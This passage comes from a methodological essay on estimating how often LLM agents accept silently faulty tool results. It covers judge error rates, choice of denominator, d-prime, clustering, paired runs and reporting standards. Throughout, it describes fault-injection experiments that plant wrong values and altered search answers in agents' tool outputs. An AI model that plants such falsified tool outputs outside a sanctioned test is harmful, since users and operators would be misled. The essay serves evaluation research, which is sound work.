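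*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. For example, in the whole-run test, the judge that was given the specific fault found 83% of acceptances, but it correctly labeled only 4 of the 20 faulty runs without an acceptance on which it gave a verdict. The denominator is therefore below 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed rate would become an error of more than ten points in the corrected rate.

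The formula also can't correct the results of a judge that finds nothing. The judge for transaction agents examined in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge finds no cases, the true rate could be almost anything, and only human labels can narrow it down. Likewise, the models that apparently never warned users about a faulty tool may have done so, unless an audit has shown that the judge recognises such warnings.

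Comparing models also requires assuming that the judge makes errors at the same rate for each of them. Suppose two models both have an observed acceptance rate of 60%, and the judge never reports a false acceptance. If it catches 95% of one model's acceptances but only 80% of the other's, perhaps because the second model writes longer and more hedged replies, the true rates are 63% and 75%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same formula to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. It measured its judge's error rates on comparisons involving AI-written reviews, then applied them to comparisons between human reviewers. It calls the assumption that the rates are the same plausible but untested. An experimenter can test whether the judge's error rates differ between models by auditing a separate sample of replies from each one.

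## How design choices change the reported acceptance rate

The acceptance rate depends on which runs the experimenter counts, even when everyone agrees on the label for each reply. In an invented example, an experimenter plants a faulty value in 200 runs on a mix of questions. The agent never calls the tool in 20 of them, which leaves 180 runs in which it is exposed to the fault.

| Response in the exposed runs | Runs |
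|---|---|
| Faulty value, no warning | 90 |
| Faulty value, with a warning | 12 |
| True value, no warning | 30 |
| True value, with a warning | 18 |
| Refusal | 10 |
| Another wrong value | 14 |
| Unreadable | 6 |

Of the 180 exposed runs, 120 are on questions the agent can answer correctly without the tool. The agent accepts the faulty value in 48 of those 120 runs. These counts give at least six different rates.

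| Calculation | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 200 | 45% | How often a user gets the faulty value without a warning |
| (90 + 12) / 200 | 51% | How often a user gets the faulty value at all |
| 102 / 180 | 56.7% | How often the agent uses the faulty value after seeing it |
| 102 / (180 − 6) | 58.6% | The same, among runs with a readable answer |
| 48 / 120 | 40% | How often the faulty value displaces an answer the agent could have given alone |
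| (90 + 30 + 14 + 6) / 180 | 77.8% | How often the agent neither gives a warning nor refuses |

The 56.7% rate counts the six unreadable runs as non-acceptances, and the 58.6% rate excludes them. If the agent had accepted the faulty value in all six, the rate would be 60%, so the true rate for exposed runs is between 56.7% and 60%.

The override rate, 40%, is how often the agent accepts the faulty value on questions it could have answered alone. On the other 60 exposed runs, where it could not have answered alone, it accepts the faulty value 54 times, or 90%. The overall acceptance rate of 56.7% combines these two rates, so it depends on how many of the questions the agent could have answered alone. If those questions made up half of the exposed runs, the overall rate would be 65%.

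The 77.8% includes 30 runs in which the user received the right answer, so it is not an acceptance rate, although a headline such as "agents miss 78% of tool faults" could suggest otherwise. The figure is useful to an operator who relies on the agent's replies to find out that a tool is broken.

### Noticing a fault, compared with a no-fault baseline

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed faults, which is closer to what the 77.8% measures than to what the other rates measure. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose simulated environments include a file system, a trading account and a vehicle. The six models were a reasoning model and an ordinary model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Every model attempted every task twice in each of five conditions, for 240 runs per model. The two Claude models then repeated all their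 runs with an extra line in the prompt, bringing the total for all six models to 1,920. Each run was capped at 15 tool calls.

| Condition | Runs analysed, of 384 | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
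| Silent wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Across the three loud faults combined, agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of runs. The 26.8% in the first row matters because an agent that complained about every tool result would notice every fault, even if it couldn't tell good results from bad ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate this ability from a general readiness to complain. Its measure is called d′ ("d-prime"):

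d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty runs in which the agent reports a problem, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free runs in which it does so. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Here z(91.3%) is 1.36, z(58.8%) is 0.22 and z(26.8%) is −0.62.

- For loud faults, d′ = 1.36 + 0.62 = 1.98.
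- For silent faults, d′ = 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84.

A d′ of 0 would mean that the agent complained equally often about faulty and correct results. Under the theory's assumptions, an observer who had to pick the faulty result out of a pair would choose correctly about 92% of the time with a d′ of 1.98 and about 72% of the time with a d′ of 0.84, compared with 50% by guessing. The agents therefore had some ability to recognise silent faults, but much less than a reader might infer from the 58.8%.

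Both values of d′ are approximate because they pool models that differ in how readily they complain, and because they compare different moments in a run. The judge looked at a call from the middle of each fault-free run, while half of the silent faults fired by the second step.

The baseline also depends on which fault-free runs are included. Kraishan calculated the 26.8% from the 306 runs in which the examined call succeeded. In the other 78, the environment apparently returned a genuine error, such as a failed login, and agents acknowledged such errors 90% of the time. Including those runs would raise the baseline to about 40%, reduce the gap between silent faults and the baseline from 32 points to about 19, and lower the d′ for silent faults to about 0.5. Kraishan was right to exclude them, since reporting a real error is correct behaviour, but if a paper gave only "the rate in clean runs",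 readers could not tell which figure was meant.

Half of the 1,920 runs come from the two Claude models because of the extra set, so each Claude model counts twice as much as each of the others in the pooled rates. This has little effect on the result for silent faults. The Claude models noticed about 60% of them, so the other four must have averaged about 57% for a pooled rate of 58.8%. In a study with larger differences between models, the weighting could change the pooled rate considerably.

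### Why the silent fault looks harmless by final state

Kraishan counted an agent as recovered from a fault if every field of the environment's final state matched the state the same model left on the same task without a fault. By this measure, the silent fault did almost no damage.

The comparison of final states missed these errors mainly because a wrong value that the agent only reads out to the user leaves no trace in the final state, and because any later lookup returned the right answer. If the agent had used a wrong order total to issue a refund, the mistake would have remained in the payment records and the comparison would have caught it.

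The measure is also noisy. Two fault-free runs matched in 84.4% of cases for the ordinary Claude model but in 41.7% for three of the other models. The overall rate was 63.3%, with a 95% interval of 53.1% to 73.2%, so the experiment could easily miss a loss of several points. Assuming that fault-free runs always end in the same state would cause the opposite error, because the silent fault would appear to have spoiled 39.6% of runs, most of which would probably have differed anyway.

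Pooling different kinds of fault can also hide a connection between noticing and recovering. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed a problem and 55.7% of the runs where they did not. But agents noticed silent faults least often, and these were among the easiest to recover from. When Kraishan compared runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had noticed. Some of that advantage came from differences between models, and the rest was not statistically significant.

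The choice of outcome affects which model looks better. Over all faults, Qwen's reasoning model noticed a problem in 67.5% of runs and its ordinary counterpart in 84.0%. But the reasoning model changed its next action more often (92.6% against 74.8%), and the two recovered about equally often. Across the three families, reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often, with no reliable difference in recovery.

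### Which runs the experimenter leaves out

Kraishan dropped 226 runs in which the planned fault never fired. In 211 of them, the fault was a missing tool or a renamed parameter, which could fire only if the agent called a particular tool. If Kraishan had kept the dropped runs and counted the faults as unnoticed, the rate at which agents noticed loud faults would have fallen from 91.3% to about 74%, and the rate for silent faults from 58.8% to about 57%. The gap would have shrunk from 32.5 points to about 17.

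Yang and colleagues use different denominators for different tools. For web search, they count only runs in which the planted answer reached the agent. For the code executor, they count every scheduled run, so a model that solved a problem without running any code would count as having resisted the fault. This was probably uncommon because the prompt told models to use the executor, but the two rates are not strictly comparable.

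The difference can be large when models choose whether to search. In the test of four frontier models, each answered the same 90 questions once with altered search results. The counts below follow from the percentages Yang and colleagues report.

| Model | Exposed runs | Accepted | Rate in exposed runs | Rate in all 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 32 | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 39 | 52.0% | 43.3% |
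| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 32 | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 44 | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Grok 4.6 has the lowest rate in exposed runs and the highest rate in all runs. Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest rate in exposed runs but ties for the lowest in all runs. The rate in all runs is more useful for estimating how often users would get the planted answer if every search were faulty. The rate in exposed runs is better for studying how a model treats a search result once it has one.

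The agent's own choices determine which runs are exposed to the planted answer, so exposed runs are not a random sample. A model that searches only when it is unsure will see the planted answer mainly on questions it cannot answer, which raises its acceptance rate. This may have happened with Claude Sonnet 5, which had the lowest override rate of the four models. Comparing models only on questions where all of them saw the planted answer partly corrects for this but leaves a smaller sample.

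Unreadable runs matter little when there are few of them, as in the main code executor test, but much more when a change to the agent produces many. Suppose a new instruction reduced acceptances in the invented data from 102 to 80 but raised unreadable runs from 6 to 46. The acceptance rate in exposed runs would fall from 56.7% to 44.4%, which looks like a substantial improvement, but the rate among readable runs would rise slightly, from 58.6% to 59.7%.

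Some experimenters exclude tasks before they plant any fault. He and colleagues tested each model only on tasks it had solved with working tools, so the models faced different tasks. For the fault that substituted a different product option, each model qualified for 18 to 22 of the 30 cases. The fault reached the agent in 96 of the first runs, but the 81% acceptance rate covers only 58 of them. He and colleagues left out control cases, runs whose label they could not decide, and five runs in which the agent never used the affected fact.

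An exposed run can also contain a fault that makes no difference to the task. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested protections for agents on τ-bench, the simulated customer service benchmark that He and colleagues used. Most of the silent faults in its order lookups did not affect what the task required. An agent can complete such a task without resisting the fault, so counting the run as a success lowers the apparent acceptance rate. He and colleagues avoided this by requiring the altered fact to be relevant to the task.

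A fault intended to be silent may also cause a visible error. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents that extract information from component datasheets, visible errors stopped many of the runs with planted faults for two of the three model families. The detection results for those models cover only the runs that finished without a visible error, 32 for GPT-5.1 and 21 for Qwen3.6-27B. Leaving out the aborted runs is reasonable in a test of silent failures, but readers need to know how many there were.

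### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Yang and colleagues ran each of their 418 search questions three times per model, for 1,254 runs at each level of plausibility. Those runs provide less information than 1,254 different questions would, because a model that accepts a false answer once is likely to accept it again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the runs on each question and calculating uncertainty from the averages. The same problem arises when several questions share a source. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the shared passages.

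Survey statisticians use the design effect to estimate how much such grouping matters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the average number of runs per task, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

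Suppose the 200 invented runs consist of 50 tasks with four runs each, and ρ is 0.5. The 180 exposed runs average 3.6 per task, so the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 2.3. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval around the 56.7% acceptance rate would be about 49% to 64%. Allowing for the repeated tasks widens it to about 46% to 68%.

The effect is larger in Kraishan's study, which has 24 tasks and about 16 silent-fault runs on each. Treating the 374 runs as independent would give an interval of about 54% to 64% around the 58.8%. Kraishan instead resampled whole tasks and got 45.7% to 71.2%, which is about as precise as 57 independent runs would give. The interval for loud faults widened much less, probably because agents notice an error message on almost any task, whereas noticing a wrong value depends on the value and what the agent can compare it with.

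Even the wider interval may be too narrow. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for grouped data understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups, and here the groups are 24 tasks. Adding more models or repetitions to the same tasks would not solve this.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repetition helps. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. The variance of a model's average score is

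(B + W / R) / N

where N is the number of problems, R is the number of runs per problem, B is the variance in difficulty between problems, and W is the variance between runs on the same problem. More runs reduce only W / R, while more problems reduce the whole expression. On this benchmark, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

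For example, suppose an experimenter can do 600 runs. With the median ratio of W to B that Zhou and colleagues found, 300 problems with two runs each would give an interval about 40% narrower than 100 problems with six runs each. They recommend two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate both kinds of variance, and as many problems as the total number of runs allows.

The correct interval also depends on whether the experimenter wants to predict scores on new problems or estimate the score on the 99 problems tested. Treating all runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. For the same 99 problems, the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because they counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random noise.

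Repetition may be more useful for agents than these figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues used a low sampling temperature, which reduces variation between a model's outputs, and each task required only one reply. Kraishan used a higher temperature on tasks with many steps, and two fault-free runs often ended in different states. A small pilot would show how much runs vary in a new experiment.

A reported rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, a detector raised no false alarms on 207 correct results. If those results were independent, the true false-alarm rate would very probably be below 1.4%. But many were repeats of the same claims, and counting each claim once raises the limit to about 11%. Similarly, five models never accepted a faulty sum in the code executor test. Each had 150 chances to accept one, which puts the upper limit on its acceptance rate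 at about 2%, but the test used only 50 different sums, and counting each sum once raises the limit to about 6%.

These intervals cover only the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues' interval for confusable search answers is about 5 points wide, but switching to transplanted answers lowered the acceptance rate by 55 points.

### Pairing each faulty run with a clean one

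A pooled baseline shows how often agents go wrong without a fault, but not which of the faulty runs would have gone wrong anyway. To address this, Gurram paired each run that had a changed tool argument with a clean run of the same model on the same task. Only pairs where the correct result could be recalculated and neither run had ended in a connection error were kept, which left 1,085 pairs from seven models. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

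| | Wrong with the fault | Right with the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the fault | 522 | 47 | 569 |
| Right without the fault | 286 | 230 | 516 |
| Total | 808 | 277 | 1,085 |

The error rate was 52.4% without the fault and 74.5% with it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two mismatched groups:

(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

Gurram's 95% interval, calculated by resampling tasks, is 18.4 to 25.5 points. Of the 808 tasks that went wrong with the fault, 522 also went wrong in the clean runs. Without those runs, a reader might attribute all 808 wrong answers to the fault.

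In 47 pairs, the run went right only with the fault. A wrong argument would rarely help an agent, so most of these results are probably due to chance, and some of the 286 changes in the other direction must be too. Subtracting the 47 from the 286 allows for this. Gurram ran each version only once, at a temperature of 0, which reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. In another part of the study, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at that setting disagreed on about 15% of labels.

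Pairing also makes comparisons more precise when the two sets of scores tend to be high and low on the same tasks, because task difficulty then largely cancels out in the differences. In an example by Miller where the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and do not vary randomly between runs, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

The 22-point effect still depends on which pairs the experimenter includes. In 351 pairs, neither run executed a tool, so the fault had no call to act on, and Gurram's program marked both answers wrong. Removing those pairs would raise the effect to about 33 points. In the 376 pairs where the faulty run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, an effect of 44.7 points. Gurram treats this figure as only descriptive, because the subset depends on what the agent did after the fault.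 Agents that make valid calls may differ from the rest in other ways.

A small effect on an individual model can be misleading. The fault raised Gemini-2.0-Flash's error rate by only 0.6 points, but that model executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulty runs and was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the fault. The fault raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate by 2.9 points, and that model executed no tool in 95 of its 175 faulty runs. For the other five models, the effect was between 24.6 and 36.0 points. Ranking the models by the size of the effect would make the two that used their tools least look the most resistant to the fault.

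An earlier version of Gurram's analysis made a similar mistake. It credited Gemini-2.0-Flash with rejecting 95% of the faults, mainly because the model rarely called a tool. It also reported how often faults that affected a run led to a wrong answer. On rereading the scoring code, Gurram found that it identified affected runs partly by whether the answer was wrong, which guaranteed a high result. Gurram withdrew both claims. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding which runs belong in the denominator without looking at the outcome.

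### What a paper should report

A reader can compare acceptance rates from different papers if each paper gives:

- The number of runs scheduled, exposed and counted for each model, with the reason for every exclusion.
- The number of runs with each response, including refusals, other wrong values and unreadable answers, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.
- Separate rates for each type of fault, and for items the model can and cannot answer without the tool.
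- The same measurements on the same tasks with working tools, preferably as pairs, with the number that changed in each direction.
- The number of different tasks and of runs per task, and a confidence interval that allows for repeated tasks.
- For any claim that agents ignored evidence, the number of runs in which they had seen that evidence before using the faulty value.
- The grader's error rates, measured separately on faulty runs in which the agent accepted the fault and those in which it did not.
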